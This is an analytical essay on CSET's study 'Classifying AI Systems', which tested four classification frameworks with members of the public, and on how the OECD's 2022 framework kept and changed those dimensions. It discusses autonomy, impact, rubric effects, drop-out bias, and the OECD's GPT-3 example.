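# CSET's "Classifying AI Systems" and the OECD classification framework

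## What did CSET set out to classify, and why?

A classification framework for AI systems is a fixed set of features, each with predefined levels, that lets different people describe any AI system in the same terms. In *Classifying AI Systems*, Catherine Aiken (2021) compared four such frameworks by having members of the public use them. Aiken directed data science and research at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University. Three of the frameworks grew out of CSET's talks with the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS). The fourth was an early version of the OECD (2022) framework. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy democracies that develops common policy standards.

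In 2020 and 2021, governments were drafting rules for AI and listing the AI they used themselves, but they had no shared way to describe these systems. CSET's work addressed that problem. The Trump administration's *Executive Order 13960* (2020) required most US federal agencies to prepare a yearly inventory of their AI uses, excluding classified and sensitive ones. The contents of an entry had not yet been decided, so the order gave the Federal Chief Information Officers Council, a committee of agency technology chiefs, 60 days to set the criteria and format. Agencies began publishing the inventories in June 2022, according to the Digital Government Hub's *2024 Federal Agency Inventories of AI Use Cases*.

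Other governments were tying obligations to risk. The European Commission proposed a risk-based AI law in April 2021. Canada already used a questionnaire to calculate the impact level of automated decision systems, and Germany's Data Ethics Commission had drawn up a pyramid that linked levels of risk to regulatory measures. Schemes like these work only if officials can identify what kind of system they are dealing with, and if officials in different departments would classify it the same way.

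### Classification instead of definition

A shared definition of AI seems the natural remedy, and one already had wide support. The OECD adopted it on 22 May 2019 as part of its AI Principles, the first intergovernmental standard on AI. It defined an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with varying levels of autonomy and can, for human-defined objectives, make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. On 8 November 2023, the OECD revised its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence*, replacing this with a definition under which a system infers from its input how to generate outputs, including content, for explicit or implicit objectives. The OECD's *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* (2026) still uses the OECD definition.

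The 2019 definition is deliberately broad because a legal instrument needs terms that will also fit future technology. When the OECD presented its first draft of a classification in 2020, it argued that policymaking needs more detail. It used lending as an example. Similar technology can recommend a film or assess a mortgage application, but an error in the mortgage assessment does far more harm. Both systems meet the definition, so a regulator cannot tell from the definition alone which one needs closer scrutiny.

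Aiken points out that existing definitions of AI vary widely, and doubts that a universal one is attainable or even desirable. Her doubt drew on earlier CSET work. In *AI Definitions Affect Policymaking*, Murdick, Dunham and Melot (2020) compared three methods of identifying AI research in the scientific literature: a keyword search, a method from the publisher Elsevier that uses machine learning to weight keywords, and a CSET model trained on the subject labels of preprints. Of the articles that at least one method identified, only 19 percent were identified by all three. Among the most-cited 1 percent of articles, the overlap was 32 percent. The choice of method can change a policy conclusion. CSET found that China had passed the United States in top AI research in 2018, while the Allen Institute for AI, using a different definition and different counting rules, projected that this would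 happen in 2025.

That evidence is about research articles, so it applies to deployed systems only by analogy. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) is more relevant. Sun, Parker and colleagues reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents and found that most official definitions derive from the OECD's frameworks. They argue that changes in those frameworks made it harder to say where an AI model ends and the system around it begins.

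Classification still requires a definition, because someone has to decide whether a thing is an AI system before describing it. All four of Aiken's frameworks therefore start from the OECD's definition. Respondents learned, for instance, that Microsoft Excel is not an AI system. Classification also does not settle where a system's boundaries lie. In *Lessons Learned*, a memo to the OECD dated 11 January 2021, CSET staff reported that they still lacked a clear unit of analysis. They could not always say where a system stops and its context starts, or whether two similar products from different developers count as one system or two. Classification does simplify the definition's role, which is now only to determine what belongs in the inventory, and leaves distinctions such as that between a film recommender and a mortgage assessor to the classification itself.

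### Two steps, two groups of policymakers

To build a framework, designers first choose characteristics of AI systems that matter to policy, such as autonomy, impact or how a system collects data, and make these the dimensions. They then define levels for each dimension, such as high, medium and low, that users can assign systems to.

The choice of dimensions depends on the audience. Aiken reviewed schemes that sort systems by technique, or by the openness of their algorithms and data, and judged them more useful to academics, investors and AI experts than to officials. Other schemes rank systems by degree of automation and often give less weight to application, risk and impact. Autonomy is also a poor marker of AI because, as Aiken notes, a landmine can be wholly autonomous without being AI.

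CSET developed its dimensions with two groups. The DHS Office of Strategy, Policy, and Plans wanted a framework to support the department's AI strategy, and Frameworks A, B and C are versions of those the office discussed with CSET. Framework D came from a working group of the OECD's Network of Experts on AI, to which CSET contributed for more than a year. The network dates from February 2020 and had more than 200 members from governments, business, academia, civil society and trade unions, according to the OECD (2021).

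The two sets of talks ran separately, but ideas passed between them. DHS officials took part in the OECD working group, whose draft drew on dimensions from the DHS talks, and the DHS frameworks use the OECD's definition of an AI system. The OECD therefore did not simply adopt a framework that CSET had designed.

### The four frameworks

| Framework | Origin | Autonomy levels | Impact levels | Further dimensions |
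|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Talks with DHS | High, medium, low, none | High, medium, low | None |
| B | Talks with DHS | Significant, some, minimal | High, medium, low | None |
| C | Talks with DHS | Action, decision, perception | High, medium, low | None |
| D | OECD expert group | High, medium, low, none | Fundamental values, well-being, no impact | Sector, critical activity, system user, data collection, data structure, acquisition of capabilities, task |

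Impact means the same thing in Frameworks A, B and C. It is high if a decision could lead to death or bodily harm, grave risk to national security, a violation of civil rights, or significant disruption of an organisation's core functions. Medium impact covers risks to networks, financial harm and disruption that the organisation can mitigate. Low impact means little or no effect on any of these. In the questionnaire for *Classifying AI Systems*, CSET also instructed users of Frameworks B and C to allow for both false alarms and misses, and to rate impact by the worst potential consequence.

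The frameworks differ over autonomy. Framework A has long definitions that turn partly on a system's capability for self-governance and its need for human help with uncertainty. Frameworks B and C replace these with a shorter account of who does what, and Framework C names its levels after the furthest step that the system takes without a human:

- **Action autonomy:** the system processes input, generates a decision and carries it out without human involvement. CSET's example was a port monitor that checks vehicles for radioactive material and determines whether to release or hold the cargo.
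- **Decision autonomy:** the system produces a prediction or recommendation, and a human has to act on it. A program that scans network traffic and reports predicted malware to administrators belongs here.
- **Perception autonomy:** the system flags information, and a human evaluates it, decides and acts. The example was a tool that marks possible personal information in a dataset for an operator to follow up.

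Decision and perception can be hard to tell apart. The malware scanner and the personal-information tool both produce a report for a human, and the classification depends on whether the reader takes its contents as a prediction or as a flag. The definitions in Frameworks B and C are identical apart from the labels, so comparing them isolates the effect of wording. Framework A differs from both in several ways, including its fourth level, "no autonomy", which Frameworks B and C replace with the option "not an AI system".

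Framework D has four core dimensions, which divide into nine dimensions:

| Core dimension | Dimension | Levels |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Sector | One of 21 sectors in the International Standard Industrial Classification |
| Context | Impact | Fundamental rights or values (such as safety, privacy, equality); individual well-being (such as job quality); no impact |
| Context | Critical activity | Yes; no |
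| Context | System user | Amateur; trained practitioner who is not an AI expert; AI expert or system developer |
| Input | Data collection | By humans; by automated tools; by both |
| Input | Data structure | Unstructured (such as text or video); semi-structured; structured (such as a table); complex structured (such as a knowledge graph) |
| Model | Acquisition of capabilities | From knowledge (such as human-written rules); from data; from data and system experience |
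| Output | Task (one or more) | Recognition; event detection; forecasting; personalisation; interaction support; goal-driven optimisation; reasoning with knowledge structures |
| Output | Autonomy | High; medium; low; none |

A critical activity is one whose interruption would seriously harm citizens' health, safety or security, or the working of essential services. For autonomy, Aiken lists "none" as a fourth level, but the questionnaire offered respondents only the other three. Unlike those in Frameworks A, B and C, the impact levels record what kind of interest a system affects and don't measure how badly it might damage that interest.

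### What a regulator learns from AlphaGo Zero

Aiken shows how a classification can be used with the example of AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. It started from the rules, built a model of good moves by playing repeatedly against itself, and often beats professional players. Under Framework A, its autonomy is high because it chooses and makes each move without a human, and its impact is low because the result affects nothing beyond the game.

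AlphaGo Zero is high autonomy and low impact, as is a virtual assistant that helps visitors navigate a website. A missile defence system that detects incoming missiles by radar and fires interceptors at them is high autonomy and high impact. Aiken concludes that AlphaGo Zero carries less risk than any high-impact system, and slightly more than a system low on both dimensions. A regulator could mark it as needing little governance and focus on systems with a different profile. An agency that classified all its systems this way could write rules for each group, instead of taking a single approach to all AI that would treat AlphaGo Zero and the missile defence system alike.

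All three systems in this comparison have high autonomy, so their classifications differ mainly by impact. The low impact rating applies only to a particular use, and a system that applied the same learning method to a task with consequences outside a game would need its own classification. The two labels alone don't determine how much oversight a system should get, because someone must decide how to combine autonomy and impact. For Frameworks B and C, CSET showed that decision in the rubric, a one-page summary table with a cell for each combination of levels. CSET suggested more oversight for the combinations in darker cells.

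### How much detail is worth having

Two labels leave out much that policymakers might want to know. But according to Aiken, adding dimensions makes a framework longer and more complex, requires users to have technical information that is often proprietary, and makes systems harder to compare. CSET explained in the OECD's *Testing frameworks for the classification of AI systems* that it considered a framework of little use unless people could understand it and use it to classify systems consistently and accurately. It therefore tested short and long frameworks side by side, and the short Framework C and the long Framework D did best.

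Conference slides from the OECD (2021) illustrate how the extra detail can help, with trial classifications of ShotSpotter, which uses microphones in 85 cities to listen for gunfire, and of a tool that predicts whether juvenile defendants will reoffend. Both are classified as critical-function systems in public administration and defence, with medium autonomy and users who are practitioners but not AI experts. They differ in their data. ShotSpotter's sensors collect public data automatically, while the reoffending tool uses personal data that people supply. That difference may matter more to a privacy regulator than all the similarities.

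Framework D has no dimension for whether data are personal, public or proprietary. The OECD's draft had one, but CSET left it out of the test, along with many others. The January memo gives the reasons. Staff doubted that a short description could tell users enough to classify the data domain, and it was unclear whether the question referred to the data that trained the system or the data it handles in use. Data provenance and dataset scale required too much jargon to explain, and data quality had no defined levels. Classifying the type of model would have meant teaching respondents five more distinctions. One of these, between supervised and unsupervised learning, overlapped with data structure because it depended in the draft on whether the data were labeled. Aiken writes that the nine remaining dimensions had the most developed definitions and labels at the time. Ease of use and the state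 of the draft shaped Framework D at least as much as policy relevance did.

None of the four frameworks has a dimension for whether anyone can reverse a decision based on the system's output, an omission that had little to do with technical difficulty. The memo suggested recording reversibility and said policymakers would grasp the point at once. Aiken agrees that a measure of impact should ideally account for it. The closest the frameworks come is in A, B and C, which describe a low-impact decision as unlikely to cause permanent damage.

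## How well could people use the frameworks?

CSET tested the four frameworks in an online survey experiment, where 361 people made 1,831 classifications of AI systems. Aiken recruited them on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. All were in the United States, had at least finished high school and held a qualification that Amazon grants to workers with a strong record. Only 13 percent reported high familiarity with AI. Aiken chose members of the public because a framework should be understandable to them as well as effective for policymakers.

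The survey had two rounds. In the first, in September 2020, 182 people used Framework A, and CSET randomly assigned 85 of them to see the rubric and 97 to work without it. In the second, which began in December 2020, CSET randomly assigned 179 people to Framework B, C or D and gave all of them a rubric. Users of Frameworks A, B and C had five systems to classify, and users of Framework D had three. Aiken reports 921 classifications for the second round, but 179 people classifying at most five systems each could have made no more than 895.

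### The systems and the scoring

For each system, respondents read a description of a few sentences, which CSET had written from public information, and chose a level on every dimension. The first round used 15 systems. The second used eight, seven of which also went to users of Framework D:

- **Aegis** detects incoming missiles and fires interceptors at them.
- **AlphaGo Zero** plays Go.
- **Caster** predicts harmful interactions between drugs, and scientists evaluate its output.
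- **C-CORE** finds icebergs and other objects in satellite images and enters them in a marine safety database.
- **SCORE** rates loan applicants and recommends whether to lend, and a human decides.
- **Facial Image Quality (FIQ)** scores the quality of face images for developers of facial recognition.
- **Search and Rescue Detection (SRD)** marks possible vessels or people in distress on aircraft video for the crew.

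The eighth was an air traffic control centre, which CSET added to see whether people would recognise that it was not an AI system.

Experts from CSET and the OECD network, usually three to five per system, settled on one correct level for each dimension. Aiken then scored every pairing of a system with a dimension, such as AlphaGo Zero's autonomy. A pairing counted as consistent if at least 65 percent of users chose the same level, and as accurate if at least 65 percent chose the experts' level. Aiken chose 65 percent to be confident, after allowing for sampling error, that more than half of users agreed. That reasoning roughly holds. In the group that used Framework A with the rubric, about 28 people rated each system, and with so few raters a bare majority could easily be due to chance. For a regulator, though, 65 percent is a modest standard, since a third of the staff could classify a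 system differently and the classification would still count as consistent.

### Impact was easier than autonomy

Framework C produced consistent classifications for 7 of its 16 pairings (44 percent). Framework D reached 51 percent (32 of 63), but most of its dimensions have no counterpart in the other frameworks. On autonomy and impact alone, it scored 43 percent (6 of 14), almost the same as Framework C. Framework C had the highest rate, 60 percent, when Aiken compared the frameworks on the five systems that all groups had classified. Frameworks C and D both had more than double the rate of Framework A without a rubric.

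Individual scores varied less. On average, users matched the experts on 51 percent of the dimensions they classified, with averages of 60 percent for Framework C and 43 percent for Framework A without a rubric. Random guessing would match about 33 percent in Framework C, which has one fewer autonomy level, and about 29 percent in Framework A. Framework C's users therefore beat guessing by about 27 percentage points, compared with about 14 for users of Framework A without a rubric.

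Impact was easier to classify than autonomy in every framework. With Framework C, users were consistent on impact for five of eight systems but on autonomy for only two. The average user of that framework got 73 percent of impact levels right but only 48 percent of autonomy levels. According to Aiken, users tended to agree on a system's autonomy when it was at the highest level. Readers can usually tell from a short description whether a system acts alone, but it is harder to tell a recommendation from a flag.

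With Framework D, for example, 76 percent of users gave Caster medium autonomy, while the experts had settled on low. Framework D defines medium autonomy as providing predictions or recommendations for human action, and Caster, according to its description, predicts drug interactions. The users' answer fits that definition at least as well as the experts' does. Aiken regards accuracy as a weaker measure than consistency because the experts disagreed among themselves and had to settle on labels without complete knowledge of the systems.

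Many systems narrowly missed the threshold for a consistent autonomy level. When Aiken lowered that threshold to a simple majority, the share of systems with consistent levels more than doubled for Frameworks B and C and tripled for Framework D. But users disagreed more widely on some systems. Aiken also calculated how often any two users of Frameworks A, B and C gave the same answer. They agreed 94 percent of the time on the impact of Aegis in Frameworks B and C, but only 28 percent of the time on the autonomy of SRD and FIQ in Framework A with the rubric, close to the 25 percent expected if two people guessed among four levels.

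In the first round, users also did badly on three systems that CSET had intended as non-AI examples. Deciding what belongs in an inventory is therefore error-prone too.

### Framework D, dimension by dimension

Users matched the experts on 30 of Framework D's 63 pairings, or 48 percent. The two pairings that were consistent but not accurate were Caster's autonomy and its impact. Aiken discusses the dimensions one at a time, and the cases mentioned there give these counts:

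| Core dimension | Dimension | Options | Systems classified accurately, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | Sector | 21 | 4 |
| Context | Impact | 3 | 4 |
| Context | Critical activity | 2 | 5 |
| Context | System user | 3 | 5 |
| Input | Data collection | 3 | 3 |
| Input | Data structure | 4 | 2 |
| Model | Acquisition of capabilities | 3 | 1 |
| Output | Task | 7, several allowed | 6 |
| Output | Autonomy | 3 | 0 |

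Users were accurate on 18 of 28 context pairings but only 6 of 21 input and model pairings. The OECD's *Enabling effective AI policies* (2022) reports the same pattern from a separate survey.

The counts are not directly comparable, however, because some questions are easier to agree on than others. In *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, a survey of ways to measure agreement between people who label data, Artstein and Poesio caution against relying on raw percentages because people agree more often by chance when there are fewer options or when one answer is much more common than the rest. Both conditions apply to the question about critical activity. It had two possible answers, so a 65–35 split counted as consistent even though two randomly chosen users would then agree only about 55 percent of the time, against 50 percent for guessing. Respondents were also reluctant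 to call any system non-critical. The experts considered four of the seven systems critical, so a person who answered "yes" every time would have matched them on four. The actual users matched them on five, which is a weaker result than their four out of seven on sector, where they had 21 options.

The experts' answers on critical activity are also open to dispute. They labelled SCORE non-critical, but most users disagreed. When the OECD classified credit-scoring systems as an example in 2022, it called them critical, because they affect whether people can get financial services.

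The task dimension has the highest count partly because its scoring was lenient. Respondents could tick as many tasks as they liked, and a system passed if enough of them ticked at least one correct task. Aiken acknowledges that allowing several answers may have raised the score. Without the task dimension, Framework D's consistency falls from 51 to 46 percent, about the level of Framework C.

Users struggled with some technical dimensions more than others. On acquisition of capabilities, between 50 and 60 percent of users gave the right answer for most systems, so the single success in the table understates their accuracy. On data structure, answers for three systems were no better than random. Aiken suggests that users lacked technical expertise and that descriptions of AI systems seldom contain the necessary information. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, because CSET did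 not vary how much information the descriptions contained. But people who said they were more familiar with AI were no more accurate than the rest, which points towards missing information.

The order of the dimensions was not stable either. After the first 38 people had used Framework D, CSET staff told the OECD in the January 2021 memo that users were doing well on autonomy and poorly on the system user. In the final results, users did well on the system user and poorly on autonomy. The memo counted simple majorities, a lower threshold than the final results used, which explains part of the change on autonomy but not all of it. With seven systems and so few raters, small differences between dimensions mean little.

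### The face-image-quality tool

Users of Framework D found FIQ the hardest system to classify, matching the experts on only two of its nine dimensions. The tool scores face images, and developers of facial recognition use the scores to judge how reliable the images are. In Aiken's view, it poses minimal risk to individual rights, yet 64 percent of respondents classified it as a risk to fundamental rights. Aiken describes FIQ as far below the threshold for consistency on impact, although 64 percent is only one percentage point below it.

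Aiken plausibly suggests that public debate about facial recognition influenced these answers, but the wording of the question probably contributed too. The questionnaire asked about "benefits and risks to individuals", and the top option covered any impact on fundamental rights or values and gave privacy as an example. Since the levels do not measure severity, someone thinking about how facial recognition uses face images could choose that option without misreading the question.

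In *Self-Service or Not?*, Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026) observed a similar leap among employees of a large industrial company who were applying the risk categories of the EU's AI Act to their own systems. On the question about prohibited practices, several participants considered how someone might misuse the system instead of how it was meant to be used, and this often led them to the wrong category. Participants were more confident when a system had a clear purpose and context of use.

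FIQ's description lacked such a context. It implied but did not state that the tool belonged to the scientific and technical sector, and respondents placed it in sectors ranging from communications to public administration. A better description might have helped respondents agree on the sector, but they would still have needed a rule for the impact question on whether to count only the tool's own effects or also those of the technology it helps to build.

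### Which differences between the frameworks are real?

CSET assigned people at random only within each round, so the comparison between Frameworks A and C is weak evidence. Between the rounds, CSET changed the autonomy labels, but it also replaced some of the systems, shortened the definitions, dropped the "no autonomy" level, added worked examples with answers and let users see definitions by hovering over a term. Any of these other changes could have helped Framework C's users.

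Frameworks B and C differ only in their autonomy labels and ran in the same round, so comparing them is a fair test of the labels. Aiken concludes that people classify autonomy better with descriptive labels (action, decision, perception) than with high, medium and low. But consistency on autonomy differed mainly between Framework A and the other two, and individual accuracy was similar in B and C. Framework C's higher overall score came mostly from impact, which both frameworks define in the same words. Clearer autonomy labels may have made the whole task easier, but with only eight systems, the gap could also be due to chance. The later post on the OECD's website refers only to "some evidence" for descriptive labels.

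The evidence for the rubric is better. People in the same round used the same framework on the same set of systems, and those with the rubric were more accurate. The difference was statistically significant at the 95 percent level, but in a one-tailed test, which is easier to pass because it looks for a difference in only one direction. The comparison used 1,820 answers, but each person gave ten, so the evidence is weaker than it would be with 1,820 independent answers.

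It is less clear why the rubric helped. According to the questionnaire, people without it read the definitions on one page and classified the systems on the next, where the definitions no longer appeared. The rubric may have worked because it kept the definitions in view. The group with the rubric also read a sentence encouraging them to use it. Either way, a rubric is worth including in a classification form, but there is no evidence that a table works better than, say, a list of definitions beside each question. CSET did not test Frameworks C and D without a rubric, so nobody knows how much their performance depended on it.

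Respondents' comments support this. Their most common criticism was that definitions were unclear, followed by a lack of examples. In the second phase of their study, Schnitzer and colleagues logged what 67 employees clicked on while using an online classification tool for the AI Act. Definitions and examples were the most popular forms of help, while only 9 percent of users opened an expert's contact details. The study did not measure whether the resulting classifications were correct, so it does not show how much the help improved users' answers.

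### The people who gave up

Framework D's score has a further problem, which Aiken does not mention. CSET staff told the OECD in the January 2021 memo that many people had abandoned this framework. Of all unfinished responses, 48 percent came from people who read Framework D and stopped, either immediately or before completing a classification. Only 10 percent came from people who stopped after reading one of the other frameworks. Among those who read the instructions but classified nothing, 76 percent had Framework D. They gave up even though they had only three systems to classify, not five.

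These figures are preliminary. They are shares of the unfinished responses, and the memo does not give the number of people who started each framework, so drop-out rates can't be calculated. Still, unless CSET sent far more people to Framework D than to the others, people were much more likely to abandon it. Aiken's published results count the people who completed the survey.

Random assignment makes the groups comparable at the start, but unequal drop-out can undo this. If the people who find Framework D confusing leave, those who remain may be more patient or better at the task than the people who finish Framework B or C. Their agreement would then make Framework D look easier to use than it is. Zhou and Fishbach (2016), in *The pitfall of experimenting on the web*, found drop-out rates of 30 to 50 percent in standard psychology experiments with online samples. They also deliberately used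 unequal drop-out to produce absurd findings, including that imagining putting on eyeliner leads to weight loss.

Dropout can also bias a score downward. *Data Replicada #6* (Joe and Leif, 2020) repeated a Mechanical Turk experiment in which one group had a harder writing task, and found that conscientious people were more likely to quit it. Careless respondents, who typed anything to get paid, made up 23 percent of those who finished the harder task and 11 percent of those who finished the easier one. If conscientious people also quit Framework D more often, its score is too low.

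In CSET's second round, 94 percent of respondents passed an attention check, so careless people were probably a small minority. That makes it more likely that the score is inflated, but by how much is unknown. The drop-outs are also evidence about usability. An official who has to complete an inventory cannot quit, so confusion that made people leave the experiment could instead lead to wrong entries.

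### Would officials do better?

CSET also recruited 11 US government employees. They matched the experts on 58 percent of dimensions, compared with 52 percent for the Mechanical Turk respondents. Like the public, they were more consistent in classifying impact than autonomy, with 57 percent of impact classifications consistent and 29 percent of autonomy classifications. Aiken suggests that such users may be better equipped for the task, but cautions that the sample is small. Only three to five employees used each framework, and four to six classified each system, so one person's answer could decide whether a classification counted as consistent.

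The officials used only Frameworks A, B and C, so the experiment provides no evidence on how well government staff can use Framework D, which the OECD was preparing to publish for policymakers.

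## What did the OECD keep and change?

The OECD kept nearly everything that CSET had tested and added much more. All nine dimensions of Framework D reappear in the *OECD Framework for the Classification of AI Systems*, which the OECD (2022) published in February of that year. They are now among 37 criteria, the OECD's term for its finer features. CSET had instead advised separating the technical details from the classification or cutting them.

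Dewey Murdick of CSET co-chaired the OECD expert group with Marko Grobelnik of Slovenia's Jožef Stefan Institute and Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic. The OECD also credits Aiken as one of ten people who researched and drafted key sections. But more than 60 experts took part, including European Commission officials, and the acknowledgements don't link contributors to specific changes. For most changes, dates and wording are the only clues to whether CSET prompted them.

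### What became of CSET's advice

CSET staff turned the draft framework into a survey, then advised the OECD in the January 2021 memo. In June 2021 the OECD published a revised draft for comment, *Public Consultation on Preliminary Findings* (OECD, 2021). It published the final text in February 2022.

| CSET's advice, January 2021 | Consultation draft, June 2021 | Final framework, February 2022 |
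|---|---|---|
| Separate or cut technical items | Some criteria labelled "optional" | 13 of 37 criteria in braces |
| Add an "amateur" level for users | Added | Kept |
| Consider whether a decision can be reversed | Users can "override or correct" output | New option: users can reverse output afterwards |
| Define levels of system maturity | Nine levels | Nine levels |
| Ask about critical functions only, not critical sectors | Both | Both |
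| Consider a check box for content generation | One example under an optional criterion | One example under a criterion in braces |

CSET's influence is clearest in the "amateur" level. CSET staff told the OECD that they had added it to the two existing levels, and the June draft has the same three in almost the same words. However, the OECD defines an amateur as a user who has no training, rather than one who requires none. This small difference matters for bank employees who use a credit-scoring system. The OECD classifies them as amateurs, which is doubtful if the bank has trained them to use it.

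CSET probably also influenced the separation of technical items. Staff proposed sorting the draft into content that belonged in the classification, content that served other goals and content that the OECD could delete. They had already discussed the idea with "Dewey", evidently Murdick, one of the co-chairs. The first question in the OECD's consultation was whether to distinguish core criteria from more technical ones. But the OECD deleted little. It kept data provenance, scale and format, which CSET had left out of its test, and the final text has further technical criteria, such as whether a model is open-source.

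The evidence on reversibility is weaker. The June draft had no option for reversing an output after the fact. The OECD added one only after the public consultation, so someone other than CSET may have suggested it. The option is also narrower than what CSET wanted to know, which was whether anyone could reverse the decision or action that followed from an output. It covers only whether users can reverse the output itself, and in the credit-scoring example the users are bank staff, not the rejected applicants. Neither the framework's summary table nor any of its four worked examples mentions reversal, so an official who relied on them could easily miss the option.

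### The OECD's own survey

CSET's best-documented influence is on how the OECD tested its draft. The OECD ran an online survey during the consultation, and in a note under the results it says they build on Aiken's report, which it misdates to 2019. Five of the survey's seven systems came from CSET's test: AlphaGo Zero, Caster, C-CORE, FIQ and the credit-scoring system SCORE. The OECD added a voice assistant and a recommendation engine for online shopping. It left out Aegis, and the final framework excludes military uses, although missile defence had been CSET's main example of a high-risk system.

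The OECD received over 850 responses, but only 151 were complete classifications of one of the seven systems, with between 7 (C-CORE) and 51 (the recommendation engine) per system. Because so few responses were complete, the results may again overstate how usable the framework is. Those who finished were also hardly typical users. They included academics, statisticians and company specialists, as well as one of the report's drafters and at least one member of the expert group.

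For each criterion, the OECD calculated what share of respondents gave the same answer and averaged this across the systems. Agreement ranged from 85 percent on the identifiability of personal data, which had two possible answers, to 52 percent on data quality. Autonomy, which had three possible answers, scored 56 percent. As in CSET's test, fewer options made agreement easier, with averages of 75 percent for questions with two possible answers and 61 percent for those with three.

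Autonomy remained difficult even though the OECD had given it new definitions. Framework D had counted giving recommendations as medium autonomy, but the June draft and the final framework use a scale from aviation:

- **No autonomy:** a human uses or ignores the output at will.
- **Low autonomy:** the system acts if a human agrees.
- **Medium autonomy:** the system acts unless a human vetoes it.
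- **High autonomy:** the system acts without human involvement.

These definitions are more precise, but only the first covers a system that supplies information and never acts on it. The survey allowed only three answers on autonomy instead of four, so it did not test the full scale.

The OECD concluded that people agreed more about specific applications than about general ones, and its results support this. Of the 24 criteria with published ratings, agreement was high on 14 for credit scoring and 11 for AlphaGo Zero, but on only 7 for the voice assistant and 4 for the recommendation engine. Sample size could explain some of the gap, because high agreement arises by chance more easily in a small group, and the recommendation engine had the most respondents. But it can't explain the voice assistant's low score, since fewer people classified that system than credit scoring or AlphaGo Zero.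 A more likely reason is that respondents pictured different uses. A voice assistant can set a timer or place an order, and the right answers about its effects depend on which use a person has in mind.

### Five core dimensions

The final framework splits the old context dimension into People and Planet, which covers those who use a system or feel its effects, and Economic Context, which covers the setting in which an organisation deploys it. The other three core dimensions correspond to Framework D's input, model and output.

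| Core dimension | Criteria without braces | Criteria in braces |
|---|---|---|
| People and Planet | Users' competence; affected stakeholders; optionality and redress; human rights and democratic values; well-being, society and environment | Potential to displace workers |
| Economic Context | Industrial sector; business function; business model; critical functions; breadth of deployment | Technical maturity |
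| Data and Input | Collection; provenance; how often data change; rights; identifiability of personal data | Structure; format; scale; quality and appropriateness |
| AI Model | Available information; model type; model building; evolution in use; central or federated learning; transparency and explainability | Rights to the model; generative or discriminative; single or multiple models; development and maintenance; deterministic or probabilistic |
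| Task and Output | Tasks; autonomy; core application area | Combined tasks and actions; evaluation methods |

Optionality is how far people can avoid a system's effects, for instance by switching to another system. A generative model produces new content, while a discriminative one predicts labels. Federated learning trains a model across several devices or data centres without pooling the data.

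The split makes the people a system affects more prominent. CSET's memo to the OECD had included a similar suggestion from Ashley Llorens of the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, who wanted the main diagram to include the user to encourage human-centred design. But the June draft still had four core dimensions, and the OECD revised it substantially after the consultation, so the similarity doesn't show that the split came from CSET.

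The business function criterion helps with a problem from CSET's test, in which staff asked whether a retail company's hiring tool belongs to retail or to administrative services. The OECD notes that uses like recruitment span several industries, and that business function matters most in these cases. Two officials might still choose different sectors for the hiring tool, but both could record that it serves human resources.

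### What the braces mark

Braces mark criteria for which objective and consistent information is hard to find. The OECD says this may be because a system is too new for anyone to know its effects on well-being, or because the details are trade secrets. The label inside the braces reads "where objective and consistent information is available", meaning that users should apply the criterion only if they can find such information. The OECD's two-page summary shortens this misleadingly, so that the marked criteria appear to be the ones with good information.

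According to the OECD, it marked criteria on which survey responses lacked consistency, on the assumption that they required in-depth knowledge of the system. The figures don't fit that account well:

| Criterion | In braces? | Average agreement | Uncertain or blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative or discriminative | Yes | 80% | 31% |
| Technical maturity | Yes | 68% | 7% |
| Scale of data | Yes | 59% | 25% |
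| Data quality | Yes | 52% | 17% |
| Optionality | No | 78% | 25% |
| Model type | No | 59% | 15% |
| Model building | No | 56% | 27% |
| Autonomy | No | 56% | 10% |

Neither the level of agreement nor the share of uncertain or blank answers seems to explain which criteria the OECD put in braces. Only the second could explain the braces on the generative-or-discriminative criterion, which nearly a third of respondents were uncertain about or left blank. But model building has no braces, even though it had the second-highest share of such answers and one of the lowest levels of agreement. Technical maturity has braces although it did fairly well on both measures.

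The survey can't have been the main basis for the marks. Seven of the 13 criteria in braces were already optional in the June draft, before anyone had taken the survey. Another four were new, and the OECD published no agreement figures for them. The survey could have prompted a new mark only for the remaining two, data structure and the potential to displace workers.

The OECD also wanted to keep criteria that are essential to a useful classification. This probably explains why autonomy has no braces, since policymakers can hardly do without it. The reason is defensible, but it means the braces reflect both how important a criterion is and how reliably people can answer it. An official who sees no braces around autonomy might assume that colleagues would classify it the same way, but on average only 56 percent of respondents agreed.

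### GPT-3 as a creative-writing tool

The OECD worked through four examples: credit scoring, AlphaGo Zero, a system that manages a factory, and GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI. Even these expert classifications contain apparent mistakes. The final text lists possible effects of credit scoring on health, the environment and work-life balance, among other things, but not on income or housing. The OECD's June draft listed only effects on income and housing, so someone seems to have copied the wrong column.

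GPT-3 posed a deeper problem because it has no single use. The OECD notes that a creative-writing application should be treated differently from one that gives medical advice, and it chose creative writing for the example. These are some of the results:

- **Users:** amateurs, who can opt out.
- **Sector:** information and communication.
- **Critical function:** no.
- **Breadth of deployment:** narrow.
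- **Autonomy:** low.
- **Scale of data:** very large.

Most of these answers describe the writing application, not GPT-3. "Narrow" means deployment in, for example, one company or one small region. That may be true of a particular writing tool, but not of a model that many companies can build products on. If the same model were used for a medical adviser, the sector would change and the critical-function answer probably would too, but the answers about training data and model type would stay the same.

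The OECD also strays from creative writing. It gives the business function as "any" and lists possible effects on free elections and arbitrary sentencing, which are more plausible for the model's other uses. The low-autonomy label is also questionable, because a writer can use or ignore suggested text at will, which is no autonomy by the OECD's own definition.

The example shows that a general-purpose model can't have one complete classification. Officials could classify the model and its training data once, then classify each application's users, sector, effects and autonomy separately. The OECD framework's structure allows this because it distinguishes AI "in the lab", before deployment, from AI "in the field". But the framework has no procedure for linking many applications to one model, and someone would have to reclassify an application whenever its use changed.

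The framework also has no criterion for generality. The OECD suggests inferring it from three other criteria, all in braces: the scale of the data, how the model is developed and maintained, and whether the system combines several tasks. For GPT-3, the answer on development and maintenance is "context-dependent", which doesn't show how general the model is.

### After generative AI

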